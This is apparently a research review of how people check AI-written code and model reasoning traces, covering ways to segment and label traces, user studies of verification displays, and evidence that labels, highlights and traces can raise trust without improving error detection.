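People seem less willing to accept a code change when they know AI wrote it. Rahman and colleagues asked participants to imagine changes that had passed all automated tests and rate how likely they would be to accept them without asking for more explanation. For refactoring that was supposed to leave the code's behavior unchanged, 52% were likely to accept a human-written change but only 20% an AI-written one. Even for low-risk cleanup, the figures were 86% and 74%. The gap was smaller for security-sensitive code, at 8% and 5%, because few people would accept either kind without an explanation.

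The researchers caution that these gaps probably overstate the effect of authorship, because the questions about AI always came second and were the only ones that mentioned explanation from a human. The answers are also about imagined changes, so they cannot show whether an authorship label would make reviewers read the code more closely or just ask more questions.

Extra caution would help only if reviewers directed it at the right place. A warning that AI wrote the weekly report code applies equally to the correct lines and the one that crashes. It might prompt a reviewer to test an empty week, but it could also lead them to object to working code. A description such as "Round the average, if there is one" would point directly to the missing condition, but only someone who had already thought of that case would write it.

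## How a model's reasoning is cut into parts and named

A pull request is already divided into files and commits, but a reasoning trace is one long piece of text, so a person or a program has to decide where each part begins before anyone can name it. Many reviewers also cannot see the trace.

### What providers show

Several of the largest providers do not release the full reasoning traces of the models they host. Developers can get only a summary or nothing. According to Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, a different model writes the summary, and no setting returns the original. The newest Claude models omit the summary unless the developer asks for it. For several of them, the service may also refuse requests to write out the reasoning in the answer.

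OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar policy, under which developers have to request a summary. The guide's sample summary opens with a bold heading, "Answering a simple question", so reviewers may receive text that is already named. Google also provides only summaries of its Gemini models' reasoning, and developers have to turn them on.

Other providers show more of the reasoning. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* explains how to read the model's chain of thought, which comes in a separate field beside the answer. Mistral AI includes the full thinking text for some of its models when the developer sets their reasoning effort to high. Anyone can download and run OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. In *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI asks services that host these models to return the raw trace in one common request format, unless the developer opts out.

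Someone who reviews a summary is checking a different text from the one the model produced. Suppose a model averages the positive readings among 4, −2 and 6 but divides their sum by three instead of two. If the summary states only that the model added the positive readings and took the average, the reviewer could tell from the answer that something went wrong, but not where. A summary can also omit a step that the model carried out, and the reviewer might then wrongly report that the model skipped it.

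### Four ways to divide a trace

When the full trace is available, there are several ways to divide it. This short one answers a question about the area of a bathroom floor, in square feet:

```text
The floor is 10 tiles wide and 20 tiles long. Each tile is 6 inches square.

The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches. That is 60 ÷ 12 = 5 feet.

The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches. That is 120 ÷ 12 = 10 feet.

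The area is 5 × 10 = 50 square feet.

Wait, let me check by counting tiles. There are 10 × 20 = 200 tiles. Each covers a quarter of a square foot, so together they cover 50 square feet.
```

The most common method starts a new part at every blank line, which gives five parts here. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes two problems with this. Blank lines may fall in the middle of a piece of code, a derivation or a list of cases, so splitting there separates lines that belong together. Some models also use few blank lines, or put only a single line break between steps, which leaves very long parts.

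Their own system has several models look for errors in a trace, and it needs numbered steps so that each model can cite where an error occurs. They start a new step only where a blank line follows the end of a sentence. This keeps more code and algebra together, but it can also join steps that should be separate. If the second paragraph about the floor ended in an equation without a period, the system would merge it with the third.

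Gwak, Son and Kim (2025) also divided traces at blank lines in *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning*, and report that their findings held when they divided the traces in other ways. But they studied whether changes in a model's uncertainty from step to step predict a correct answer, so their result does not show which divisions suit human readers.

Splitting the reasoning about the floor after every sentence gives ten parts. The parts are more even in size, but many make little sense alone. Without the sentence before it, "That is 60 ÷ 12 = 5 feet" doesn't tell the reader what measures 5 feet. A simple program may also wrongly split the text at the period in an abbreviation.

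A real trace can have hundreds of parts. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) splits 1,500 responses to math problems into 410,991 sentences, or about 274 per response. That average includes many short answers from models that don't show a trace. The seven models with full traces wrote about 10,400 tokens (word fragments) per problem, or roughly 500 sentences.

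A program can instead split the reasoning at transition words, which often appear when a model changes direction. The floor trace has one, "Wait", which splits it into the solution and the check. *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces* (Wang, Liu and Ren, 2026) splits traces at paragraphs that start with words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". It then estimates how strongly each part influenced the model's prediction of the correct answer, and calls the most influential parts important.

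In traces that all reached the correct answer, a small model, Qwen3-8B, judged that 49% of the unimportant parts and 26% of the important ones broke off before reaching a point that the next part could build on. Reviewers would have to read these unfinished parts and would have trouble naming them. If a model never writes "Wait", its whole trace stays in one piece. Gwak and colleagues note that transition words can be more common in correct traces than in incorrect ones, so "Wait" isn't a reliable sign of a mistake.

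The remaining option is to ask a second model to divide the trace by meaning. This model might group the second and third paragraphs about the floor, because both convert a dimension to feet. None of the simpler methods would do that. In *SafeRBench*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o divide traces into the smallest parts that still made sense, to find where a model's reasoning about a harmful request became unsafe. They also tried BERT, an older type of language model, but it missed subtle changes in the direction of the reasoning.

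A second model is less predictable than a fixed rule. Wang, Singh and colleagues warn that it may divide the same long trace differently each time. They worry more that it may change the wording as it copies the text, so that reviewers no longer see the original.

### The partition rule

The partition rule prevents such changes by requiring that the parts, joined in order, reproduce the original trace exactly, including punctuation and spacing. If the trace is T and its parts are s₁ to sₙ, then s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ = T, where the plus sign means joining text.

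Even a small change could defeat the purpose of a review. If the floor trace contained the mistake 60 ÷ 12 = 6 and the second model corrected it to 5 while copying, the reviewer would approve a step that the first model got wrong. If the second model introduced a mistake instead, the reviewer would blame the first model for it. Models can make such corrections without mentioning them, and a reviewer who sees only the divided version cannot notice them.

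A program can easily enforce the rule by joining the parts and rejecting any version that differs from the original. It can also number the sentences in advance and ask the second model only for the numbers where new parts begin. The program then cuts the text, so the second model never has to copy it.

Following the rule does not guarantee sensible parts, because a trace left whole or divided after every letter also satisfies it. A program that divides a summary can reproduce only the summary, not the reasoning it left out. The names are separate from the text, so a part can preserve its text exactly and still have a misleading name.

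### Names for kinds of steps

A step-type label is a name for the kind of move a passage makes, such as "plan" or "verify". Li and colleagues took theirs from Alan Schoenfeld's theory of how people solve mathematical problems, which he developed from hundreds of hours of video of students and mathematicians thinking aloud. The scheme has seven kinds of episode:

- Read: take in the problem.
- Analyze: work out how its parts relate.
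- Plan: commit to an approach.
- Implement: carry it out.
- Explore: try out possibilities.
- Verify: check whether something is right.
- Monitor: take stock of progress or confusion.

Li and colleagues added the label Answer for the point where a model commits to its final result, and gave every sentence one of the eight labels. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), a study of which reasoning steps matter, uses a different set of eight labels for types of steps.

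Labeling hundreds of thousands of sentences by hand would take too long, so Li and colleagues had a model do most of it. They first labeled 7,067 sentences themselves, from responses to nine of their 100 problems, and tested four models against these labels. GPT-5 matched their labels most often, on 86.3% of sentences. Its kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.83.

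This is good enough to study patterns across many traces, but a reviewer would notice the errors. At that rate, about 70 labels in a 500-sentence trace would differ from the researchers' choices. Some of these differences may be matters of judgment, since "maybe this works, let me see" could reasonably be labeled exploring or verifying.

Gao and colleagues used six labels designed for safety, including one for inferring what the user wants and another for directly harmful content. They compared GPT-4o with 35 people who each labeled 100 samples, and its labels exactly matched theirs 89.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.845. They conclude that GPT-4o divides traces about as well as experts do. These scores can't show which scheme is better, because the traces, the labels and the size of the parts all differed. People can also agree on a part's name but disagree about where it begins, so researchers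 ideally measure both.

Step-type labels may help reviewers decide which traces to read most closely. In 500 traces from five models, Li and colleagues found that answers were more likely to be wrong when the model spent more of the trace exploring. Correct answers were more common when the model followed exploring with monitoring or more analysis. But harder problems probably cause both more exploring and more mistakes, and reviewers can't tell from the pattern which step is wrong.

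The labels are also too broad to guide someone through a single trace. Implement and Analyze together covered 67% of the text in DeepSeek-R1's traces, so reviewers would keep seeing the same two names and would still have to read each passage to learn its purpose.

### Naming the parts of the floor trace

The table gives each paragraph of the floor trace a step-type label and a subgoal label, with "compute" as a plainer word for Implement.

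| Paragraph | Step-type label | Subgoal label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read | Note the floor's size in tiles and the size of a tile |
| 2 | Compute | Convert the width to feet |
| 3 | Compute | Convert the length to feet |
| 4 | Compute | Multiply width by length to get the area |
| 5 | Verify | Check the area by counting tiles |

Three of the paragraphs have the same step-type label, "compute", so a reviewer looking for the width can't tell which one contains it. With the label "Convert the width to feet", the reviewer can find the right paragraph and check whether it does that conversion.

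The difference matters more when a step is wrong. In a faulty version without the final check, the second paragraph might end, "That is 60 ÷ 10 = 6 feet," and the model would report an area of 60 square feet. A reviewer who sees the name "compute" may check only the arithmetic, which is correct. The name "convert the width to feet" gives the reviewer a reason to also check whether the model divided by 12, the number of inches in a foot.

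Wang, Singh and colleagues give a harder example from an olympiad problem, where one step claimed that every root of rᵏ + rᵏ⁻¹ + … + r − k = 0 other than r = 1 has an absolute value below 1. The claim fails when k is 2, because the equation becomes r² + r − 2 = 0, whose other root is −2. The label "Analyze" would be accurate for this step but wouldn't help anyone find the mistake, while "Show that every other root is smaller than 1 in size" would give the reviewer a claim to test with a small value of k.

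The label "Verify" can still help reviewers find where a model checked its own work, or notice that it never did. In the floor trace, the subgoal label gives the same information and also includes the method of checking.

Agreement is harder to measure for subgoal labels because people write them in their own words. One person might write "convert the width to feet" and another "find how wide the room is", and both would be right. Researchers would have to judge whether two labels mean the same thing, instead of counting how often people chose the same item from a list.

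### How large the parts should be

Very small parts save the reviewer little work. If each sentence in a 500-sentence trace had its own subgoal label, the reviewer would have to read 500 labels as well as the trace, and would still have to work out which sentences belong together, which segmenting is supposed to make unnecessary.

Parts that are too large can hide an error. Dividing the faulty floor trace at transition words would leave it in one piece, perhaps labeled "find the area of the floor". That label does not mention the conversion from inches to feet, so it does not prompt the reviewer to check it. A reviewer who reports an error in this part also has not located the error, because the part contains the whole solution.

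A reasonable size for a part may be a passage that produces one result for later steps to use. The second paragraph about the floor produces the width in feet, so a reviewer who has checked it can remember "5 feet" and forget the inches. Longer traces may need two levels, with a few large parts that open to show smaller ones. Li and colleagues labeled only sentences because that made it easier to compare many models, though they mention earlier work that labeled both paragraphs and sentences. They don't claim that sentences are the best size.

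The size of the parts also affects scores for locating an error. The faulty floor trace has four paragraphs and seven sentences, so someone who guesses which part contains the wrong conversion has a one in four chance with paragraphs and a one in seven chance with sentences. A study that compares ways of dividing a trace therefore needs to score everyone against the same steps. Wang, Singh and colleagues did this by keeping the original step boundaries for scoring when they tested their system on Hard2Verify, a set of 200 solutions to advanced math problems in which people had marked the wrong steps. On average, about four of the nine steps in each solution were wrong, so random guesses would often have been right.

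## Experiments with people checking structured reasoning

Few researchers have tested whether the format of a model's reasoning affects how well people check it. Two experiments counted the errors people located, and their results seem to conflict. In one, people did better with interactive displays than with plain text, while in the other, they did best with plain step-by-step text. Two other studies used longer traces but measured understanding and opinions instead of errors found.

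### Interactive displays of school mathematics

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had students at two American universities check solutions to school math problems. They analyzed results from 125 students after dropping four whose times suggested guessing or distraction. Each student saw ten solutions of four to seven steps, all in the same randomly assigned format, with no time limit. The student decided whether each solution was correct and, if not, typed the number of the wrong step.

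The paper illustrates the four formats with the bathroom floor problem:

- Plain text gave the problem, the solution in step-by-step paragraphs and the answer.
- Interactive text showed one step at a time, with buttons for moving back and forth. A second panel held the problem and a summary of its key numbers, and each quantity had its own color wherever it appeared.
- The program format turned each step into a line of simplified code and tracked the value of every variable.
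- The graph format drew quantities as boxes and connected them with lines for the operations.

In a graph of the floor problem, a line would connect the width in inches to the width in feet. A reviewer could see where the second number came from without searching the text, which should reduce extraneous load.

| Format | Correct judgments | Wrong step identified | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
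| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Program | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

Students were reliably better at judging solutions and locating errors with each of the three interactive formats than with plain text. The evidence was strongest for the graph (p = 0.003 for judgments) and weakest for interactive text (p = 0.047). The interactive formats did not differ reliably from one another in accuracy, and no two formats differed reliably in how long students took.

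However, before comparing pairs of formats, the researchers ran an overall test for each outcome, and the paper reports the same result for judgments, localization and time (H = 13.12, p = 0.004). Three different sets of data would almost never produce the same statistic, so at least two of these results are probably copying mistakes. The result for time is especially doubtful because the averages were within seven seconds of one another and individual times varied widely.

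The mix of solutions also makes the accuracy scores hard to interpret. Nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who marked every solution as incorrect would have scored 90%, which is higher than any group's average. A format could have raised scores just by making students more suspicious.

The interactive formats probably helped students find the errors. They improved localization by 13 to 19 percentage points, compared with 7 to 12 points for judgments. Localization is better evidence because students can't identify the wrong step from suspicion alone.

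The study provides much less evidence about false alarms because each student saw only one correct solution, for a total of about 31 per format. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance. They wanted to include nine types of error, and adding nine correct solutions would have made the session long enough to tire people.

The nine types included wrong calculations, missing steps and faulty unit conversions. Students saw one solution of each type, and the formats did not differ reliably on any single type. The study therefore cannot show whether a graph helps people notice something missing, like the guard in the averaging function, or mainly helps them find mistakes that are visible on the page.

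The study also can't show which feature helped. Even the interactive text format, which was closest to the plain solution, added a second panel, a summary, colors and buttons all at once. Students rated the features separately, and 97% of those with the graph were neutral or positive about seeing one step at a time, compared with 57% of those with the program format. To find out which features improved checking, an experiment would have to remove them one at a time, because the ratings only measure what students liked.

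Zhou and colleagues estimated mental effort from response time, without a standard load scale or a second task. The differences in response time were small and unreliable, so they are only weak evidence that the interactive formats reduced load.

### Different ways of writing out a solution

The second experiment changed the text of the solutions as well as their structure. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, used six different prompts to get solutions from GPT-5. The four most relevant formats are:

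- Plain steps: the model thinks step by step.
- Plan, then solve: the model states a plan before carrying it out.
- Subproblems: the model lists smaller questions and answers them in order.
- Template: the model adapts a general method for that type of problem.

The other two were a direct answer, which is poorly suited to finding faulty steps, and several solutions with a vote on the answer.

In the subproblem format, the faulty floor trace might look like this:

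```text
1. How wide is the floor in feet?
The width is 10 × 6 = 60 inches. That is 60 ÷ 10 = 6 feet.
```

2. How long is the floor in feet?
We already know that the floor is 6 feet wide.
The length is 20 × 6 = 120 inches. That is 120 ÷ 12 = 10 feet.

3. What is the area of the floor?
We already know that the floor is 6 feet wide and 10 feet long.
The area is 6 × 10 = 60 square feet.
```

Each question works much like a subgoal label. The format also repeats earlier results, so readers don't have to look back but have more text to read. It repeats the wrong width twice, and by the third part, "6 feet wide" reads like an established fact.

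Lim and colleagues recruited participants from university courses, and the analysis includes 50 of the 64 who started. Each person worked on one kind of problem: arithmetic, logic, or factual questions that required combining several pieces of information. In the error-finding task, each person saw one problem in all six formats, in random order. Some versions contained a planted error. The solutions were short, averaging just under four steps.

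| Format | Noticed a problem in a flawed trace | Located the wrong step | False alarms on correct traces | Chose it as most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 21 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 11 |
| Plan, then solve | 23 of 24 | 12 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 13 |
| Subproblems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 11 |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 7 |

People noticed that something was wrong about equally often in every format, but how often they could say where the error was varied by format. In the paper's main figures, people located the error 95.5% of the time with plain steps, 90.5% with subproblems and 57.1% with plan-then-solve, excluding people who missed the error or answered "I cannot determine". Across all flawed traces, people located the error in 88% of those with plain steps, 73% of those with subproblems and 50% of those with a plan.

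The false-alarm rates were 7.7% for plain steps, 20.8% for subproblems and 19.2% for plan-then-solve. Answering "I cannot determine" about a correct trace counted as a false alarm, so some of these people may have been unsure rather than mistakenly objecting.

Each of these percentages comes from about 25 judgments, and Lim and colleagues report no significance tests for them. A standard exact test on the published counts gives p-values of about 0.24 for the difference in false alarms between plain steps and subproblems, and 0.29 for the difference in localization, so both could easily be due to chance. The difference in localization between plain steps and plan-then-solve is harder to attribute to chance, at about p = 0.01. But the test treats every judgment as if it came from a different person, and this difference is one of the largest among many possible comparisons.

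The comparison between plain steps and subproblems has another weakness. The researchers planted errors in arithmetic and logic problems in every format, but in factual questions only in the subproblem and template formats. Errors in factual questions may be harder to locate because these questions came with about 156 words of text to check, which could have lowered the score for subproblems. The comparison between plain steps and plan-then-solve is fairer because both formats had errors in the same kinds of problems.

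It is unclear why people had so much trouble locating errors in the plan-then-solve format, and the paper does not report which wrong steps they chose. A plan gives the reader another step to suspect, and a mistake in carrying it out may look like a mistake in the plan. None of the 12 people who located the error identified its type correctly, compared with 10 of 21 for plain steps and 11 of 19 for subproblems. The errors planted in this format may have been more ambiguous.

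Participants also saw the same problem six times, which made the task unlike an ordinary review. By the third version, a participant might know the answer and could compare the new solution with earlier ones. Random ordering keeps this familiarity from consistently favoring one format, but with so few participants, some formats may still have come later more often than others.

People's preferences did not match their performance. Plan-then-solve got the most votes for overall helpfulness, but only two more than plain steps. Thirteen people said subproblems made it easiest to find where the reasoning went wrong, and 10 said plain steps did. Yet on a separate problem, people rated plain steps the easiest to understand, at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for plan-then-solve and 3.3 for subproblems.

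Lim and colleagues also asked people which step led most directly to the final answer. Agreement, corrected for chance, was low in every format: 0.30 out of a possible 1 for plain steps, 0.26 for plan-then-solve and 0.19 for subproblems. Stating the purpose of each part did not lead people to agree on which part mattered most, though agreement does not prove that people are right.

### When errors are rare

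Nearly half of the plain-step traces in this experiment were flawed. Errors may be much rarer in everyday use, so reviewers would have many more chances to raise false alarms than to find errors.

Suppose reviewers as accurate as the participants check 100 traces, 10 flawed and 90 correct. With plain steps, they would locate the error in about 8.8 of the flawed traces (a rate of 21/24) and raise false alarms on about 6.9 of the correct ones (2/26). The table gives the same calculation for the other two formats.

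| Expected result in 100 traces, 10 of them flawed | Plain steps | Subproblems | Plan, then solve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed traces in which reviewers notice a problem | 9.2 | 9.2 | 9.6 |
| Errors located | 8.8 | 7.3 | 5.0 |
| False alarms | 6.9 | 18.8 | 17.3 |
| Share of all reported problems that are real | 57% | 33% | 36% |

The paper's rates for locating errors, 95.5% with plain steps and 90.5% with subproblems, leave out reviewers who missed the error or could not choose a step. In ten flawed traces, reviewers would therefore locate fewer errors than the 9.6 and 9.1 obtained by multiplying those rates by ten.

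The difference in false alarms matters more as errors become rarer. If half the traces were flawed, 92% of the problems reviewers reported with plain steps would be real, compared with 82% for subproblems. With only 10 flawed traces in 100, those figures would fall to 57% and 33%. Subproblems would also produce about 12 more false alarms per 100 traces, or about two extra hours of work if a colleague needed ten minutes to settle each one.

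These numbers illustrate the calculation more than they predict what would happen in practice. With so few judgments, a 95% range for false alarms runs from about 2 to 22 for plain steps and from about 8 to 36 for subproblems, so plain steps could actually produce more false alarms than subproblems. Reviewers who seldom see an error might also become less suspicious, and so raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors.

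### Named phases in long traces

Plain text might work well for a four-step solution but not for a trace of several hundred lines. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared raw traces from the model DeepSeek-R1 with two displays that divide a trace into named phases.

Their system, ReTrace, first splits the trace at line breaks and numbers the pieces. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, groups consecutive pieces into phases and smaller subphases, names them and writes a short summary of each. ReTrace then uses the numbers to put the original text under the summaries.

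The names are step-type labels. The main phases cover defining the problem, finding a first solution, refining and verifying it, and giving the final answer. Subphases have names such as "Try Alternative". The summaries are closer to subgoal labels because they refer to the particular problem. For example, one summary for a question about saving up for a wallet describes adding up the available money and working out how much more is needed.

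The names can be misleading, even in the paper's own example. In the wallet trace, Gemini gave the name "Correction" to a passage that recalculates the total and gets the same answer. A reviewer who trusted the name might search for an earlier mistake that did not exist. The summary beneath the name accurately describes the passage as a check of the arithmetic.

Eighteen people used both displays and the raw text, with a different problem for each of the three. One display arranged the phases as blocks that opened to show more detail, and the other placed them along a timeline.

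| Measure | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the person's summary of the model's strategy, out of 2 (median) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Error in estimating how much of the trace was verification, in percentage points (median) | 14.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Found where the model became confident, out of 18 people | 11 | 13 | 8 |
| Ease of the task, out of 7 (median) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| NASA-TLX workload, lower is better (median) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15.0 |
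| Judged the model's answer correctly, out of 18 people | 17 | 17 | 16 |

The strategy summaries are the best evidence of improved understanding, because two researchers scored them without knowing which format the person had used. But Felder and colleagues give no p-value for the difference. The large improvement in estimating verification is weaker evidence, because both displays showed the share of each phase on screen, so people could read the answer instead of working it out from the trace.

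Compared with raw text, blocks had reliably lower workload ratings and the timeline was rated reliably easier to use. Seventeen of the 18 people preferred one of the displays, and one compared the raw trace to "a book without chapters". The time people took did not differ reliably. The study did not measure load during the work, so it shows only that the task felt easier.

The study also provides almost no evidence about finding errors. The researchers do not report planting any errors. Participants judged whether the final answer was right, rated how sound the reasoning was and pointed out redundant steps, but they did not have to find an incorrect step. Nearly everyone judged the answer correctly in every format. One problem was to find the total number of clips someone sold in April and May, which participants could work out without reading the trace.

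The phases could still help a reviewer decide what to read. Verification and refinement made up about 65% of the steps in the trace about clips and 88% of those in a trace about a historical war. One participant noticed that the model had already solved all three problems by the end of the second phase. A reviewer with little time could start there, then look for places where the later checking changed something. But a mislabeled phase might lead that reviewer to skip a passage that changed the answer.

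### A display that marks suspected errors

ReasonDiag, presented in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), goes further and points to steps that may be wrong. Before building it, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models and asked them to find errors in a sample trace. Several complained that the trace was too long and had no summary. Four said they could not trace conclusions back to the statements that supported them.

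The system divides a trace into sentences, labels each with a step type and groups them into sections with short summaries. It draws lines from each conclusion to the earlier steps it depends on. A program checks factual claims against web searches and uses a logic solver to test whether conclusions follow from their premises. The display marks suspected errors in red and shows which later steps they may affect.

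The program is tuned to miss few errors, so it also flags many correct steps. In a test on 13 traces, it found about 80% of the wrong steps, but only about 31% of the steps it flagged were wrong. One mistaken flag could lead to others, because the program also treats later steps that depend on a flagged step as suspect. In one trace, it rejected a true statement about sums of consecutive integers, which led to 18 flagged steps in a row. Reviewers must therefore dismiss many of the program's false alarms as well as avoid raising their own.

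Chen and colleagues then had 16 people use ReasonDiag on two faulty traces and interviewed them. One, a mathematics undergraduate, examined a 97-step solution. She followed the red lines back from the final answer to a subtraction where the model had written that it would borrow one from the thousands but had not reduced the thousands digit. With the links, she didn't have to search the text for every earlier result that fed into the answer.

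On average, participants rated ReasonDiag 6.25 out of 7 for locating wrong steps and 6.00 for judging whether the reasoning was correct. The paper concludes that it works better than plain text alone, but the interviews had no plain-text condition, and the researchers do not report how many errors participants found. Participants may also have succeeded because the system marked the errors, rather than because the structure was clearer.

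Structure also had drawbacks. One participant said that with many crossing lines, "it becomes impossible to tell which node connects to which". Another found that even when the display pointed to a wrong step, explaining why it was wrong took considerable thought. Chen and colleagues similarly found that people could quickly confirm factual errors when the system supplied evidence, but took longer to confirm subtle logical errors.

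### Why the results seem to conflict

| Study | People | What they compared | Material | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 125, one format each | Plain steps and three interactive displays | Solutions of 4 to 7 steps | In 9 of every 10 solutions |
| Lim and colleagues | 50, all formats | Solutions from six kinds of prompt | Solutions of about 4 steps | In about half of the plain-step traces |
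| Felder and colleagues | 18, all formats | Raw text and two displays with named phases | Full reasoning traces | No planted errors reported |
| Chen and colleagues | 16, one display | Nothing | Two long traces | In both traces |

The first two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Plain text did worst in one and best in the other, but they compared it with different kinds of added structure. The plain text in both was already divided into steps, and people could name the step they thought was wrong, so neither study compared structured reasoning with a solid block of text.

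Zhou and colleagues added structure mainly to the display. Colors, variables and graph lines helped students trace a number to its source, while the solution stayed largely the same. Lim and colleagues added plans, questions and templates to the text, which gave people more to read without drawing links between the steps. Their prompts also changed the wording, length and level of detail, so the structure may not have caused the differences.

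This suggests that seeing how steps depend on one another helps reviewers more than extra text about the steps. That would fit the finding that programmers kept returning to earlier lines to look up values, and the complaints in the ReasonDiag survey about tracing premises. But nobody has tested it directly, and the graph's advantage over interactive text was not reliable.

The proportion of errors could also explain part of the conflict. If a more elaborate format makes people slightly more willing to object, accuracy will rise when nine solutions in ten are wrong, because most of the extra objections will be right. When half the traces are correct, many of the same objections will be false alarms. This can't explain why localization improved so much in the first experiment, but it means the interactive formats might have produced more false alarms on a balanced set.

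Short solutions are also a weak test of whether segmenting reduces load, because a person can probably keep track of four steps without help, particularly when the text stays on screen. Segmenting could reduce load more in longer traces, but neither study of long traces compared how many errors people located with and without the added structure.

None of the four studies separated the effect of a boundary from the effect of a name. The subproblem questions came with different solution text, and ReTrace added boundaries, names, summaries and an interactive display at once. Separating the two effects would require the three groups described earlier, each seeing the same text either whole, divided, or divided and named.

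None of these studies asked people to write the names themselves, though a fourth group could do so. Felder and colleagues had people summarize the model's strategy, but used the summaries to test understanding, not to help people check the trace. It is therefore still unknown whether a reviewer who had to name the second part of the floor trace would be more likely to notice the division by 10.

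## How structure can raise trust without improving checking

A label can make code or reasoning look more reliable as well as easier to read. If reviewers then look less closely, they may save effort but miss errors. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 measured how explanations, highlights and reasoning traces affect people's trust in AI output and their ability to reject wrong answers. None tested subgoal labels, but their results suggest when labels could mislead.

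### From easy reading to a skipped check

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes something in. People often mistake this ease for a sign that a text is correct or that they have understood it. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which fluent explanations made people feel that they understood more without improving their comprehension. It also cites a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues, in which even explanations with no useful content could influence trust.

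A heading also sets readers' expectations. Someone who has just read "return None if count is zero" may look only for code that resembles such a check. Finding some confirms that the heading is plausible, but the code could still be wrong.

Suppose the averaging function ended like this:

```python
    # return None if count is zero, otherwise compute the average
    if not readings:
        return None
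    average = total / count
    return average
```

The condition `not readings` is true only when the list is empty. With the readings −2 and −5, the list is not empty but `count` is zero, so the division still fails.

A reviewer reads the label, which matches the requirement to return None when no reading is positive. Below it they see the `if` and `return None` they expected, so they may never work out what the condition tests. Without the label, they would have to interpret the condition to learn when the function returns None, and might notice that it is wrong.

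The false label also defeats the check of matching labels to the clauses of the requirement, since returning None now has a label.

### Highlights and faster decisions

Highlighted chain of thought is a way of prompting a model to mark the key facts in a question and the places where its answer uses them. The marks appear as colored highlights, so a reader can trace a number in the answer back to the question.

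In *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025), 63 students each judged ten AI answers to arithmetic and reading questions. Half the answers in the pool were wrong. One group saw the highlights and the other saw the same text without them. Students had up to two minutes per answer and could not use scratch paper.

| Measure | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47.3 seconds | 62.4 seconds |
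| Correct answers that people accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers that people rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

Students with highlights decided about 25% faster, but they accepted 45% of the wrong answers, compared with 28% for the others.

The paper reports no significance tests. If its margins are standard deviations across students and the groups were about equal in size, the highlight group's lower score on wrong answers is unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01), but its higher score on correct answers easily could be (p ≈ 0.4). The researchers also counted running out of time as rejecting the answer. Students without highlights were slower, so this rule may have raised their score on wrong answers and lowered it on correct ones.

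Students accepted one wrong answer to a problem in which someone has ¥90 toward a music festival that costs ¥420, and a youth club will pay a fifth of the cost. The model calculated the club's share, ¥84, but never subtracted it, so it answered that the person still needed ¥330 instead of ¥246. The model had highlighted the right facts, but the highlighting could not show the missing subtraction.

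Whether highlights are worth using depends partly on how often the model is wrong. If people judged 100 answers, 10 of them wrong, at the rates in the table, they would accept 4.5 wrong answers with highlights instead of 2.8 without, but reject 14 correct ones instead of 19. They would make fewer mistakes in total, but the highlights would do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer were over three times as bad as rejecting a correct one. If the model were right less than about 75% of the time, people would make more mistakes with highlights than without.

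In Zhou and colleagues' study, students were better at locating errors with an interactive format that used matching colors, but they had no time limit and had to name the wrong step whenever they rejected a solution.

### Reasoning traces and overestimation

Fernandes and colleagues studied whether reasoning traces help people judge their own performance. In their experiment, 559 people worked on ten logic problems with a chatbot. The problems were like those in the LSAT, the American law school admission test. One group saw only the chatbot's answers. Another saw each answer with a summary of the reasoning, and a third saw the full trace and then pressed a button to reveal the answer. The models alone got five of the ten problems right.

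| Average | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems people thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |
| Trust in the AI, out of 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Appeal, from −3 to 3 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 1.32 |
| NASA-TLX workload, out of 100 | 43.9 | 45.6 | 45.2 |

Everyone overestimated their performance, but only people with full traces did so reliably more than people who saw just the answers. They rated their own performance no higher than the others rated theirs, but they solved fewer problems and did not notice. Both kinds of trace raised trust without improving scores, and workload ratings did not differ reliably.

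People who found the chatbot more interesting and exciting to use tended to overestimate themselves more, and this appeal accounted for part of the traces' effect on overestimation. Once the analysis included appeal, trust did not help explain the effect. Fernandes and colleagues think people treated a fluent, enjoyable exchange as evidence that they had done well.

By the paper's estimates, though, appeal explains only about a fifth of the extra overestimation with full traces. Trust and appeal were closely correlated (0.65), which makes their effects hard to separate. People also rated both after the task, so the analysis can't show that appeal caused the overestimation.

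The lower scores may not be due to the traces either. The full-trace group used gpt-oss-20b and was the only group with the button, while the other groups used GPT-5. The researchers chose problems on which the two models scored equally, but the models may have differed in how well they answered people's follow-up questions.

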